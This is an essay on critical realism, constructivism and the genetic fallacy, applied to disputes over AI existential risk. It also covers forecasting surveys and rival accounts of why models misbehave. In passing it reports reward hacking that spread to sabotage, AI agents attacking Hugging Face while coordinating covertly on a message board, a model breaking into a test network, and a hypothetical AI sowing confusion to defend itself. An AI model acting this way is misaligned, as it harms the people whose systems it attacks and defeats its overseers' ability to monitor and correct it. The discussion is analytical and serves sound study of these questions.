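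The best-known figures on extinction come from a series of surveys that AI Impacts' *FAQ* dates to 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In 2023, 1,321 respondents estimated how likely it was that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 5 per cent, but the mean was 16.2 per cent because some gave much higher figures. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an audience's answers to a similar question at Harvard, with the word "unimpeded" added. The median answer before the event fell between 40 and 60 per cent. The audience had chosen to attend a talk on the subject, which probably helps explain why its members were more worried.

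Individual estimates are even harder to compare. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, notes that two AI researchers, Geoffrey Irving and Marcus Williams, made different assumptions in theirs.

| Who gave the estimate | Time limit | Stated condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers surveyed in 2023 | none | none | 5% (median) |
| Evan Hubinger | ten years | none | above 10% |
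| Geoffrey Irving | none stated | none stated | about 50% |
| Marcus Williams | three years | no regulation or coordinated slowdown | 70% |

The survey question includes permanent disempowerment, while the three individual estimates are about extinction. The conditions attached to the estimates matter as much as this difference in outcome. Someone who accepted Williams's 70 per cent, but thought there was a 90 per cent chance of regulation or a slowdown, would see only a 7 per cent chance that neither happens and humanity goes extinct. That person might sound far more alarmed than Hubinger while expecting a similar level of risk.

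Small changes in wording can have large effects on forecasts. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that two descriptions of AI able to do people's work led to median dates more than 69 years apart. To avoid arguments over definitions, the Forecasting Research Institute specified in its spring 2026 survey that AGI must outperform 90 per cent of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It then asked when most of the panel would *agree* that such a system existed. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance of this before 2100 and, if it happened, expected it in 2050.

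This makes the forecast easier to check, but its object is the panel's future opinion. A system could meet the standard before the panel agreed that it had, or the panel could agree too soon. The date is also little evidence of catastrophe, since 57.5 per cent of the experts expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a more recent survey, in which more than half of the researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced AI. Someone can hold that policy preference while thinking that disaster is unlikely.

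Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the 2023 question to 241 AI models from 33 developers. The median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a much narrower range than among human experts. The models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, which probably included earlier surveys, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 241 separate investigations would be.

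*Why They Disagree* offers a reason why experts remain so divided. Koçak and colleagues used several language models to break down arguments from the Lex Fridman podcast into premises about current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. Of the 209 conclusions they found about existential risk, 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral. When they paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from other speakers, 82 per cent of the pairs contradicted each other. The opposing speakers mostly disagreed about forecasts and causes, and rarely about current facts. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, agree about the present state of the technology and that extinction would be unacceptable, but disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure.

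The study covers the guests of one podcast, and the language models had to supply unstated premises for about three quarters of the conclusions. Still, we would expect this result if the dispute is largely about systems that do not exist yet. More tests of current models may not reduce the disagreement unless they address a cause the two sides disagree about, such as whether AI assistants can protect people from manipulation.

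### Sudden and accumulating routes

A single probability of catastrophe can also hide a disagreement about mechanisms. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* traces sudden, or decisive, catastrophe to two theses associated with Bostrom. The *orthogonality thesis* is that a system's intelligence and its goals can vary independently, so a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal. The *instrumental convergence thesis* extends the argument about being switched off to any other obstacle to the machine's goal, including people. In Bostrom's example, a superintelligence told to make as many paper clips as possible works out that people might switch it off and that their bodies contain atoms it could use.

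Kasirzadeh also recounts a scenario attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine told to solve the Riemann hypothesis takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers. Claude has now helped to prove the hypothesis without doing so. This is only weak evidence against the scenario, which requires a machine that pursues its goal without limit and can defeat anyone who objects. It does show that a machine can be good enough at mathematics to help prove the hypothesis without behaving like Minsky's.

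On the accumulative route, no single system needs such powers. Kasirzadeh lists six kinds of social risk that could build up, including misinformation, loss of privacy, malicious use and damage to political and economic stability. Much of what the hypothesis describes already exists, so it depends less on unbuilt machines. Researchers could look for evidence in the condition of banks, courts and news media over many years, whereas evidence for the decisive route must come mainly from the powers and tendencies of AI systems.

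Kasirzadeh compares the accumulative hypothesis to climate change, in which many small emissions add up to a dangerous total. Greenhouse gases collect in one atmosphere, and physicists understand how they warm it, but wrongful arrests and false news stories do not obviously add up in the same way. Both might reduce trust in institutions, but researchers would have to show that they do, and that the institutions do not recover between harms. Kasirzadeh does not try to locate the threshold for collapse, so the hypothesis gives little basis for predicting when it would happen.

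Some definitions of "catastrophe" can exclude this route. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Kasirzadeh quotes, reserves the word for a single decisive event. Two people who expect the same future could answer the same survey question differently if one follows Ord's usage and the other follows Kasirzadeh's. The routes may also combine. The AI system that Christiano described in Toronto would defend itself by spreading confusion, which would be easier in a country whose citizens already distrusted their government and news media. A forecaster who estimated the two routes separately and added the results would miss this interaction.

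## How the origins of an idea should affect belief in it

Few people can test an AI system themselves, so most have to decide how far to trust researchers, executives and critics who disagree. The history of AI risk talk seems relevant to that decision. Someone who learns that the subject developed among a few donors, internet forums and science fiction readers may take its warnings less seriously. That history cannot change a machine's causal powers, but it might show that these people would have given the same warning even if there were no danger, in which case their warning is not evidence of danger.

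### The genetic fallacy

The *genetic fallacy* is judging a belief true or false by its origin when that origin has no bearing on its truth. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, thinks the term probably appeared in the 1920s or 1930s, when it meant confusing the logical structure of a scientific theory with the theory's history. Ward (2010), in *The Value of Genetic Fallacies*, connects the fallacy with a distinction that philosophers have widely accepted since at least 1938, when Hans Reichenbach published a book using it. The distinction is between the *context of discovery*, which is how someone came to an idea, and the *context of justification*, which is whether there are good reasons to believe it.

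Klement gives the example of a politician who takes a position on gun control only because a study showed that she would lose the election otherwise. Her motive doesn't make the position wrong. People might admire her courage if she had lost campaign donations over it, but that wouldn't make it right. Similarly, an executive may warn of extinction to get publicity, and a researcher may give up a good salary to issue the same warning. The researcher is more likely to be sincere, but sincere beliefs about machines are often wrong.

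The Nazis restricted smoking, and people sometimes cite this as an argument against smoking bans. The Blog of the APA's *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (2021) explains that this argument fails because there is overwhelming independent evidence that smoking is harmful, which people would have found even if the Nazi party had never existed. On this account, the origin is irrelevant because of the other evidence. If Nazi officials' belief had been the only reason to think smoking harmful, their reasons for believing it would have mattered a great deal. In philosophy, a *debunking argument* is an attempt to undermine a belief by exposing its historical or psychological origins, as Friedrich Nietzsche tried to do with conventional morality.

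Bhaskar also thought that social scientists could criticise the sources of people's beliefs, but only under two conditions. In a 1986 passage that Lacey quotes in *Neutrality in the Social Sciences*, he requires them to have adequate grounds for supposing that a belief is false, and grounds for supposing that the source helps to explain it. They may then condemn the source, other things being equal. A critic who traces warnings about AI to donors' money has met at most the second condition. To meet the first, the critic would need evidence that the warnings are false, and most of that evidence would have to be about AI systems.

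### When a belief's history is evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI and is one of the best-known people warning of extinction from AI, finds the idea of a genetic fallacy strange. In *The Genetic Fallacy*, he asks what could make a belief reliable if not its causes. People who cannot evaluate a chess position trust the move that the chess computer Deep Blue recommends because they understand how the program searches for it. Critics of talk about AI risk rely on the same principle when they ask what produced the belief in AI catastrophe.

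Klement agrees that origins can support a belief, for example when the fact itself caused the belief or when the believer used a reliable method. Using origins to show that a belief is false is harder. A magic eight ball, a toy that answers yes-or-no questions at random, is right about half the time. Someone who learns that a friend consulted one should ignore the answer, but has no reason to believe the opposite. To conclude that a belief is probably false, one would have to show that its source is wrong more often than right, and Klement thinks such sources are rare.

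Beliefs about future AI systems complicate this, because a machine that nobody has built cannot have caused anyone to believe in it. But a belief can also be well founded if it comes from some other fact that makes it likely to be true. An engineer's belief about an unbuilt bridge, for example, may come from facts about steel and wind. Likewise, a person's expectation of an AI takeover may be evidence if present facts about machines influenced it, but not if the person would have expected a takeover whatever those facts were.

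Probability theory makes this more exact. Suppose a reader starts with a 10 per cent belief that a certain kind of AI system is dangerous, or odds of 1 to 9. To account for new evidence, the reader multiplies those odds by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the danger is real divided by its probability if it is not. The numbers in this example are only illustrative.

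| Evidence | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A community that would assert the danger equally often either way asserts it | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 10% |
| A community that is more likely to assert the danger if it is real asserts it | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3 | 25% |
| An independent test gives an alarming result | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 36% |

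Suppose the reader trusted the community and raised their estimate of the danger from 10 to 25 per cent, then learned from a historian that its members would have raised the alarm whether or not the danger was real. The reader should return to 10 per cent, not drop to zero. Going below 10 per cent would require thinking the community *more* likely to raise the alarm when there is no danger than when there is. The test result still moves the reader from 10 to about 36 per cent, whoever first had the idea.

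A critic can object that the reader's starting belief has origins too. If the reader arrived at 10 per cent by reading the community's books, counting the community's assertions as further evidence would count the same thing twice. The critic may think that anyone who had never met these ideas would start at 0.1 per cent, and that one alarming test would raise this only to about 0.5 per cent. The objection is reasonable when there is very little evidence, but the origins of the idea matter less as independent evidence builds up. Five such tests, if they were independent of one another, would raise even the critic's belief from 0.1 to about 76 per cent.

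The same method shows how much evidence a second believer adds to the first. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand of them are no better evidence than the guru alone. Goldman shows that a follower's agreement can add nothing even if it is not automatic, as when the follower is 80 per cent likely to agree whether the guru is right or wrong. The second person's agreement is evidence only if that person is more likely to agree when the first is right than when the first is wrong.

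This condition is easier to meet than it may seem. Goldman points out that the second person can learn an idea from the first and still provide evidence for it, by considering objections that the first person overlooked and finding that they fail. Suppose a reader puts the probability that the danger is real at 25 per cent on one researcher's word. A colleague who learned the argument from that researcher has checked it, and would agree with probability 0.8 if the danger were real and 0.4 if it were not. The colleague's agreement raises the reader's probability to 40 per cent. So before dismissing AI safety researchers' agreement because they read the same book as students, a critic would have to show that they would have accepted the book's argument however bad it was.

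Laypeople can sometimes judge this from a person's record. Goldman's example is a prediction of an eclipse in Santa Fe on a certain day in 2130, which only an expert can assess now but anyone in Santa Fe will be able to check on the day. Some claims about AI also become easy to check, such as a claim that a model will be able to do a certain task by a certain date. A researcher who predicted danger from every new model, including those that turned out to be harmless, would resemble the community in the first row of the table, as would a sceptic who dismissed every model in advance.

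Klement also says that a debunking history is a legitimate reply to a common form of argument, which holds that the best explanation for a widespread belief is that it is true. For example, someone might argue that the best explanation for many experts' fear of AI catastrophe is that they have seen something worth fearing. A historian can reply that recruitment and funding explain their fear better. If the historian is right, that argument fails, but arguments that don't rely on the experts' opinions are unaffected.

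### Bhaskar's criterion for choosing between theories

Judgemental rationality is the thesis that some socially made theories deserve more belief than others. It needs a defence because nobody can compare theories from a standpoint outside history. Critical realists begin that defence with the fact that people make mistakes. In *Realism and Social Science*, Sayer argues that if people's knowledge produced the world, they could never be wrong about it, but they often find that the world is not as they expected.

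In 1986 Bhaskar adapted an idea from the philosopher Imre Lakatos to propose that one theory is preferable to another if it can explain almost everything the other explains, "plus some significant phenomena" that the other cannot. Isaksen quotes and examines this criterion in *Critical realism as a fractal philosophy* (2024). Bhaskar's example is Albert Einstein's theory of relativity, which explained more than Isaac Newton's mechanics. Bhaskar gave particular weight to theories that describe a deeper level of reality or bring separate findings together. He also allowed people to suspend judgement, and to return to a theory they had rejected if new research supported it.

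Isaksen asks who must find the phenomena significant. Physicists before Einstein already agreed on many of the facts that Newton's theory failed to explain, so they could see that relativity had explained something important. Social scientists often disagree about what is important, so two rival theories may each win by their own supporters' standards. Isaksen's answer is *immanent critique*, or criticising a position by its own standards. A theory's supporters should try to explain what their opponents regard as significant, which requires them to understand the rival theory well enough to identify it.

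Bhaskar's criterion is also a transitive object, since people made it at a particular time. Isaksen defends it partly by applying it to itself. Lakatos had argued that his account of science explained the history of science better than earlier accounts did, and so passed its own test for scientific theories. This kind of consistency is desirable but proves little, since a rule that people should believe whatever the oldest book says would also pass its own test if the oldest book contained the rule. Particular cases support the criterion better, because in them a theory that explains more facts can usually also be shown to be wrong in more ways.

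### The roundtable of 2024

Critical realists disagree about what judgemental rationality is based on. In *Roundtable* (Isaksen, Vandenberghe and colleagues, 2024), six of them discussed the concept. Jamie Morgan called it the aspect of critical realism that receives the least attention. He thought it followed easily from belief in an independent world, but conceded that a philosopher would deny that this belief strictly entails it.

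Ruth Groff went further and said that judgemental rationality was "simply an assertion" when Bhaskar first presented it. In her view, he was responding to Thomas Kuhn, whose history of scientific revolutions had led many readers to think that scientists change theories arbitrarily. Bhaskar asserted that rival theories overlap enough for people to argue rationally about which is better. Groff thought there were good philosophical reasons to believe that any field *can* progress in this way. Whether a given field does so is an empirical question, and she was more confident about biochemistry than about political science.

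Leigh Price gave judgemental rationality a larger role. She noted that scientists who study open systems cannot simply check whether an effect always follows its cause. Global warming may appear to pause, for example, because volcanic dust is reflecting sunlight. Price said that scientists therefore need judgemental rationality both to eliminate theories that cannot account for all the evidence and later to correct the one that survives. Groff partly disagreed, because she thought that the powers things have, rather than judgemental rationality, justify expectations about unobserved cases.

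Dorothea Schoppek asked who gets to judge scientific theories. A scientific judgement can have political effects, so making one is also an exercise of power, and researchers' training and communities influence which theories they consider. She was uncomfortable with explanatory power as a criterion because someone still has to decide which explanation is better. She also pointed out that researchers who call one future more likely than another can strengthen or weaken people's confidence in the alternatives. This applies to AI, where a forecast of a takeover may attract money to safety research or persuade people that nothing can stop the technology.

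Frédéric Vandenberghe accepted explanatory power as a criterion for judging scientific theories, but he thought people also judge social theories by their moral and political value. He faulted Rom Harré's social theory partly for being of little use in transforming society. Groff responded by warning against deciding which theory is true by what one wants to achieve, and said she would reject a bad theory "because it's not true". Vandenberghe replied that he agreed with her about truth and meant only that social theorists also need moral standards.

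Groff's rule is the right one for claims about causal powers, because a model's ability to break into a network does not depend on anyone's politics. Vandenberghe's moral standards become relevant when people decide which dangers deserve the most attention. Schoppek's question is harder, and critical realists have no agreed procedure for answering it. A person who cites judgemental rationality in a dispute about AI has said that one side may have better reasons, but still has to give those reasons.

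### Two explanations of misbehaviour

The usual criteria can be applied to two rival explanations of why AI models misbehave. On the *reading account*, models misbehave because they learned from text in which AIs misbehave, so people who write about AI catastrophe are partly responsible. On the *reward account*, training rewarded models for high scores even when they cheated, and the habit of cheating spread to other situations. People who dislike talk of AI risk may prefer the reading account, and people who distrust AI companies may prefer the reward account, but neither preference is evidence that the account is true.

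The reading account and the reward account each explain something the other does not. Tice and colleagues changed how often models chose a misaligned action by changing only their training text, before any training that rewarded high scores, which the reward account cannot explain. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that a model began to misbehave more widely as it learned to cheat on programming tasks, which the reading account alone would not predict.

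MacDiarmid and colleagues also found that giving the model permission to cheat removed most of its other misbehaviour, which is hard to explain on either account. On a simple version of the reward account, the misbehaviour should have continued, because the model still cheated and was rewarded. The reading account does not explain why a sentence permitting cheating should affect sabotage.

A combined account does better. On this account, a model may learn from human writing what kind of character cheats, and a reward for cheating may then make it act more like that character in general. Cheating with permission does not suggest a bad character, so rewarding it need not have this effect. The internal pattern that Wang and colleagues found links misaligned models to the speech of morally dubious characters, which is independent evidence for part of this explanation. The combined account meets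 Bhaskar's criterion fairly well because it explains the main findings on each side, accounts for an awkward result and identifies part of a mechanism.

The combined account fits these results partly because people already know them, so it still has to survive a test it could fail. Researchers could train one model on ordinary text and another on text with far fewer villains, then reward both for the same kind of cheating. If the combined account is right, the cheating should lead to less misbehaviour of other kinds in the second model. If other misbehaviour spread just as widely in both, the reward account would look more plausible.

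### How funding can bias the choice of tests

Funders can affect what people learn from such an experiment even if nobody falsifies a result. Goldman cites an analysis of published studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5 per cent of those sponsored by drug companies. The companies may have paid mainly for studies of drugs that already looked promising, compared them with weak alternatives or left disappointing results unpublished.

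Similar choices could distort the evidence about AI in either direction. A nonprofit whose donors fear a takeover has a reason to look for alarming behaviour, while a company that sells a model has a reason to look for reassurance. Suppose the nonprofit runs five independent tests, each with the table's probabilities of an alarming result, and, if any are alarming, publishes just one of those results. A reader who thinks this was the only test will raise the probability that the danger is real from 10 to 36 per cent. But five tests would produce at least one alarming result 97 per cent of the time if the danger is real, and 41 per cent of the time if it is not. A reader who knows this should raise the probability only to about 21 per cent.

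A company can mislead people in the same way by publishing only good news. One reassuring result from a single test should lower the reader's belief from 10 to about 6 per cent. If the company ran five tests and would have published any reassuring result, that result should lower the reader's belief only to 9.7 per cent, because the company was almost certain to get one. In both cases the published result may be accurate. Readers can allow for the selection only if they know how many tests the company ran, which is a good reason for testers to announce their tests in advance and report every result.

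Goldman thinks a bias shared by a whole field is harder for outsiders to detect, because the other experts they might consult have it too. For example, members of a field that competes for money may habitually exaggerate how much their evidence proves. Specialists in AI catastrophe and specialists in AI's present harms both compete for funds and attention, so both groups have an incentive to exaggerate. Criticism from a rival field can help, as long as the critics examine the evidence and not just the funding.

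Companies can also influence which tests outsiders run, because they control access to their models. For example, the terms of Wijk and colleagues' investigation of the attack on Hugging Face excluded training, where they might have found evidence for or against the reward account. The experiment with two sets of training text would also be expensive. The companies that could most easily run it on large models have a stake in the result, because evidence for the reward account would count against their training methods, while evidence for the reading account would put much of the blame on other people's writing.

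## Whether the distinction ends the dispute between realists and constructivists

Critical realists claim to keep what is right in both realism and constructivism, and so to end the dispute between them. If they are correct, people who trace AI risk to a subculture and people who trace it to machines could accept each other's findings. Part of this claim holds up well, because a person can consistently believe both that people make their theories of AI risk and that AI systems have powers that do not depend on those theories. But people who hold both beliefs can still disagree about a great deal, and some constructivists deny that anyone is justified in holding the second.

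### What critical realists promise

In *New Essays in Critical Realism*, Dean, Joseph and Norrie describe Bhaskar's method as keeping what is true in each of two rival positions. Positivists are right that the nature of an object limits what people can truthfully say about it. Conventionalists, who regard scientific theories as agreements among scientists, are right that people always describe nature from the standpoint of a particular time and place.

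Bhaskar makes the same kind of complaint about the social sciences, where he says positivists overlook interdependence and followers of hermeneutics overlook intransitivity. In the chapter that Ehrbar annotates, Bhaskar adds that both errors prevent social scientists from criticising what people believe. Positivists have little reason to study beliefs if they forget that beliefs help to produce social life. Followers of hermeneutics have nothing to check beliefs against if they think nothing exists beyond them.

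Many people suppose that realists claim privileged access to the truth, but Sayer argues in *Realism and Social Science* that realism implies the opposite, because if the world is independent of what people think, nobody can assume that their thoughts match it. People know the world only "under particular descriptions", using whatever discourses they have, though some descriptions are better than others. Sayer also accepts that people construct the social world, partly from knowledge. But this is more likely to be past knowledge than the knowledge of researchers now studying that world, so social scientists mostly *construe* the social world and seldom construct it. This is less true of AI researchers, who may test one model and then help to train the next.

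Dave Elder-Vass went further toward constructivism, arguing in *The Reality of Social Construction* (2012) that social scientists should be both realists and social constructionists. (Writers in this debate use "constructionism" and "constructivism" more or less interchangeably.) In his account, language, discourse and knowledge shape what people do because members of groups hold one another to shared norms, and these groups have causal powers. On this view, a constructivist who says that talk of extinction has changed how governments spend money is making an ordinary causal claim that a realist can investigate.

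### An earlier quarrel about the environment

In the 1990s, sociologists had a similar dispute about environmental problems. Constructivists studied how scientists, campaigners and officials had turned global warming into a public issue. Realists objected that constructivists examined climate scientists closely but gave little attention to the companies and think tanks that attacked them. Some constructivists cited the George C. Marshall Institute as evidence that the science was in dispute, though it was a conservative think tank whose leading figures were physicists with no expertise in climate science.

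In *From a 'Sociology of Nature' to Environmental Sociology*, Woodgate and Redclift (1998) tried to move beyond the narrower forms of constructivism while still leaving room for interpreting meanings. They drew on *coevolution*, the idea that societies and their environments change in response to each other.

Constructivists replied that realists were refuting a position that hardly anyone held. Critics had charged that constructivists deny the existence of environmental problems and contribute nothing to managing them. Burningham and Cooper (1999) answered in *Being Constructive* that most empirical studies use a mild constructivism that little resembles this description, and that the critics had misdescribed even the more radical form. They also defended both researchers who study people's moral and political claims without taking sides, which may still give others material for social criticism,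 and researchers who openly take an environmental or political position.

They were probably right that few people hold the extreme view. In *The Social Construction of What?*, Hacking (1999) looked for writers who think that everything, including the planet Mars and the taste of honey, is a social construction. He noticed that the philosopher John Searle attacks this view without naming anyone who holds it, and that another philosopher, Sally Haslanger, could cite only two pages of one book as an example of it.

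The realists Ted Benton and Raymond Murphy argued that refusing to take sides can do harm, regardless of how many people hold the extreme view. If a sociologist describes every claim about the climate as a construction and won't say which has better evidence behind it, this helps companies that profit from pollution, because they need only to keep the public in doubt. Bruno Latour, whose own work had inspired many constructivists, came to share this worry. In his 2004 essay *Why Has Critique Run out of Steam?*, he feared that extremists were using arguments about social construction to destroy hard-won evidence, and asked why it burned his tongue to say that global warming was a fact.

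The argument about whether environmental problems are real had largely died down by the end of the following decade. Realists used critical realism to concede that people construct their understanding of nature, while insisting that science provides evidence about it. Constructivists disowned the extreme view. But the two groups went on doing different work. Some sociologists analysed claims about forests and emissions, while others used measurements to study how societies affect both. The distinction had helped each side stop accusing the other of absurdity, but it took temperature records and atmospheric physics to show who was right about the climate.

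Bhaskar's distinction would do less to settle the dispute over AI, because many critics of AI risk talk do not deny that machines have powers of their own. When Hanna and Bender call rogue machines a fantasy, they rely on a claim about what language models can do, so they and Christiano disagree about what is true of the machines. The distinction cannot end that argument because both sides already rely on it.

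### Hitting the table

In *Death and Furniture*, Edwards, Ashmore and Potter (1995) defend a more radical position, which they call relativism. They apply that label to constructivists and several other groups, and they count Bhaskar among their opponents. Their title refers to two things realists appeal to when an argument goes badly. "Furniture" stands for solid objects that nobody can deny, as when a realist thumps the table and says that this, at least, is not a social construction. "Death" stands for suffering that nobody should deny, such as the Holocaust.

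When a realist thumps a table to show that there is a world outside language, the thump refutes the relativist only because everyone present understands it as an argument. Edwards and colleagues call this the realist's dilemma: a realist cannot point to an unrepresented world without representing it. The hand strikes only one part of the table, once, and only one person feels it, so the audience must also let that part stand for the whole table, and the table for everything else the realist wants to call real.

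Edwards and colleagues add that realists choose tables because they are easy cases. The disputes that lead to table-thumping are usually about something less solid, such as madness, social order or a scientific theory, and pointing to the table makes the disputed claim seem more solid.

Another case concerns causal powers. Rob Kling, who studied the social side of technology, wrote that killing a platoon of soldiers is much harder with a dozen roses than with well-placed bullets. Keith Grint and Steve Woolgar replied that someone stubborn enough can treat every step from the trigger to the death as a matter of interpretation. Without denying that people get killed, they argued that a fact seems purely technical when it would take great effort to show that it is social.

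The moral objection is that relativists cannot condemn anything. The sociologist Ian Craib, reviewing a relativist book after an air raid on Tripoli, wrote that the victims "were not killed by words". Edwards and colleagues answer that relativists have commitments like everyone else and must argue for them without assuming they are simply true. They add that people often appeal to reality as a reason to do nothing, as when they tell a reformer to face facts.

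Their account describes some arguments about AI very well. Someone who hears that AI risk is a story may reply that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's test network every time. That result is as hard to deny as a table, but citing it can make the claim that AI systems will soon take control of the world seem equally certain, when that claim has much less support. The warning that everyone will die can work like a "Death" argument, by making it seem indecent to ask how the speaker knows. A realist should welcome criticism of both moves, because neither provides the missing evidence.

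The relativist conclusion does not follow from the fact that science and philosophy involve persuasion. Sayer accepts that they are rhetorical in this broad sense, but he denies that this cancels their dependence on logic. A person who shouts "Fire!" in a theatre performs a social act that powerfully affects the audience, but there is still a fact about whether the theatre is on fire. Likewise, showing that an appeal to a test result is rhetorical does not show that the result is wrong.

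Edwards and colleagues also say that reality can only be reality as people know it, and is therefore "produced by, not prior to, inquiry". Bhaskar would call this inference the epistemic fallacy. Holland uses *linguistic fallacy* for the version that erases the difference between social reality and the language people use to describe it. The break-in at Hugging Face shows what is wrong with the inference. About a week passed before anyone connected the attack with OpenAI. As a relativist can point out, investigators produced the description "OpenAI's agents did it" after the attack. But it describes something that happened earlier, so anyone who accepts the description accepts that the event came before the inquiry.

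Sayer's main argument for realism is that people find out they were wrong. OpenAI's staff believed that each agent was working alone, but the agents' message board existed regardless of that belief. Relativists can reply here too that what people call discovering an error is one consensus replacing another, and that the new one may also be replaced. But this does not explain why the old consensus failed when it did, whereas realists can simply say that the agents were communicating.

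Edwards and colleagues would probably ask how anyone established *that*, and the argument could go on indefinitely. They acknowledge this impasse and count it as something of a victory, since they present relativism as scepticism and not as a rival theory of the world. Bhaskar's distinction cannot break the impasse, because it assumes that objects exist independently of our knowledge, which the sceptic does not grant. But the impasse has few practical consequences. Edwards and colleagues say that relativists have no difficulty with reality as the ground of everyday life. A relativist in charge of a bank's computers would therefore have the same reasons as a realist to repair a flaw that an AI model had found.

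### Whether thought and object are too far apart

Brown (1999), in *Developing Realistic Methodology*, disagrees from the opposite direction. Brown shares the critical realists' hope that social science can help free people, but thinks they have separated knowledge from its objects so completely that they cannot explain how anyone knows anything.

According to Brown, Bhaskar holds that a thought does not resemble its object at all, and that the two are related only as cause and effect. Bhaskar's method for social science starts from a concept that people use, such as "wage", and works back to the hidden social structure that makes the concept possible. Brown argues that this method cannot work if the concept and the structure have nothing in common. The concept would then show only that *some* structure had produced it, and the social scientist would have to guess which.

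Brown compares the social scientist to a biologist who can look at an egg but cannot open it or watch it hatch. The biologist could propose mechanisms that would produce an egg but would have no reason to propose one that turns the egg into a chicken. Similarly, Bhaskar's method yields structures that keep producing the same results, although critical realists insist that societies change in kind.

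A critical realist can reply that people propose structures by analogy and then keep the one that explains most. Brown accepts that people can do this, but doesn't think it is how they actually reason. For example, nobody tests whether a tenant must have a landlord. Sayer sensibly recommends working through such connections before doing empirical research. But Brown finds it almost inexplicable that this should reveal anything about real objects if thought shares nothing with them.

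Brown's own solution comes from the Soviet philosopher Evald Ilyenkov's interpretation of Baruch Spinoza. When people trace a circle in the air, their hands move in the same shape as a round object. On this account, to have an adequate idea of a circle is to be aware of making that movement. The idea and the object are distinct but share a form.

Realists can best respond by conceding part of this. A thought can carry information without looking like its object, as a fuel gauge's needle shows how much petrol is in a tank. But the gauge works only because the needle's positions follow the same order as the amounts of petrol, and that is a kind of shared form. If Bhaskar denied even this much, he went too far. Critical realists can give up the denial without losing much, because the distinction between transitive and intransitive objects requires only that a theory and its object be two separate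 things. A street map and a town are separate things, even though the streets are in the same order on both.

The comparison with the egg also does not fit trained models well. Researchers can save copies of a model during training and examine its internal activity, so they can in effect open the egg and watch it hatch. The comparison fits AI companies better, since outsiders see their products and public statements but little of how they make decisions. It best fits models that nobody has built yet. Predicting what they will be like requires reasoning forward from present mechanisms to new effects, which Brown points out is the reverse of the method Bhaskar recommended.

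### Hacking's simpler distinction

One can accept Bhaskar's distinction as useful and still doubt that it needs his philosophy. Hacking clears up many of the same confusions by asking exactly what someone claims is socially constructed. One of his examples is a book on the social construction of women refugees. The book is about the classification "woman refugee", not the obvious fact that wars and persecution drive women from their homes. Canadian lawyers, officials, activists and the women themselves developed the classification, and it can determine whether a woman may stay in Canada.

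Hacking therefore separates *objects*, which are in the world in an ordinary sense, from *ideas*, which include theories and classifications. He puts words such as "truth", "fact" and "reality" in a third group and advises caution with them, because dictionaries define them in terms of one another and their meanings have changed a lot.

Writers can easily slip from an object to the idea of it without noticing. Hacking admits that he once wrote of child abuse that "it" was a real evil and that "it" was nevertheless constructed, using the word first for the behaviour and then for the concept. The literary theorist Stanley Fish made a different mistake when he defended constructivists against physicists. He argued that balls and strikes in baseball are both real and socially constructed, so quarks could be both as well. Hacking replies that strikes would not exist without the rules of baseball,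 but that quarks, if they exist, do not depend on any human rules.

People can make the same mistake with "AI risk", since a historian may use the term for the idea and an engineer for the danger. Asking Hacking's question is enough to show that they need not disagree, without any theory of mechanisms, tendencies or domains of reality.

A critical realist can reply that we learn very little about something by calling it an object. People who study AI also need to know how a model can have an ability it is not using, and why a laboratory result may not hold elsewhere. Bhaskar's account of powers and open systems helps explain both. But a modest idea of dispositions, which Kantians and regularity theorists can also accept, explains most of this. Hacking's distinction is therefore enough for sorting claims about AI risk, though Bhaskar's account is more useful for interpreting the evidence about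 them.

Hacking did not expect his distinction to end the dispute, and said he did not want it to. He wanted constructivists and scientists to understand better what they disagree about, and he identified three points on which they remain divided. The first is contingency, or whether a successful science could have developed along quite different lines. The second is whether people discover a structure that the world already has or impose classifications on it for convenience. The third is whether evidence alone explains why so many scientific findings last, or influences from outside science also help explain it.

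All three can arise over AI among people who agree that models have dispositions. If the study of AI safety had grown out of aviation, for example, researchers might have concentrated on near misses and maintenance, and might never have needed the concept of a scheming machine. Nobody knows whether they would have prevented as many accidents, and separating ideas from objects does not help anyone find out.

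Evidence can have some bearing on classification. Wang and colleagues found an internal pattern which suggests that, in the models they studied, "misaligned" corresponds to something in the model and is not just a label for assorted answers that researchers dislike, as a sceptic may suspect. Another classification might still have been more useful.

Hacking also distinguishes classifications that affect what they classify from those that do not. A woman may act differently after learning that officials consider her a refugee, but calling a particle a quark does not change it. Labels for AI models do not fit neatly into either group, because a label leaves a stored model unchanged but may affect its successors by appearing in their training text. This could happen even if no model is aware of the label, so people can study the effect without first deciding whether machines are conscious.

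### Three arguments about AI

Some critics argue that the danger of AI catastrophe is unreal because the idea comes from an ideology. Under Bhaskar's distinction, this conclusion does not follow, because an idea's origin does not determine whether machines are dangerous. Hacking makes a related point using the sociologist Karl Mannheim's notion of *unmasking*, which means weakening an idea's hold on people by exposing the purpose it serves. Mannheim distinguished this from refuting the idea.

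Constructivists would be unwise to rely on such arguments anyway, because their opponents can use them too. *Fabricating Nature* (Kidner, 2000) traces the view that nature is a social construction to industrial societies' long-standing tendency to absorb the natural world into the human one. If a dubious origin were enough to refute a theory, Kidner's history would refute constructivism. The critics' argument is only a reason to give less weight to what the ideology's followers say without other evidence.

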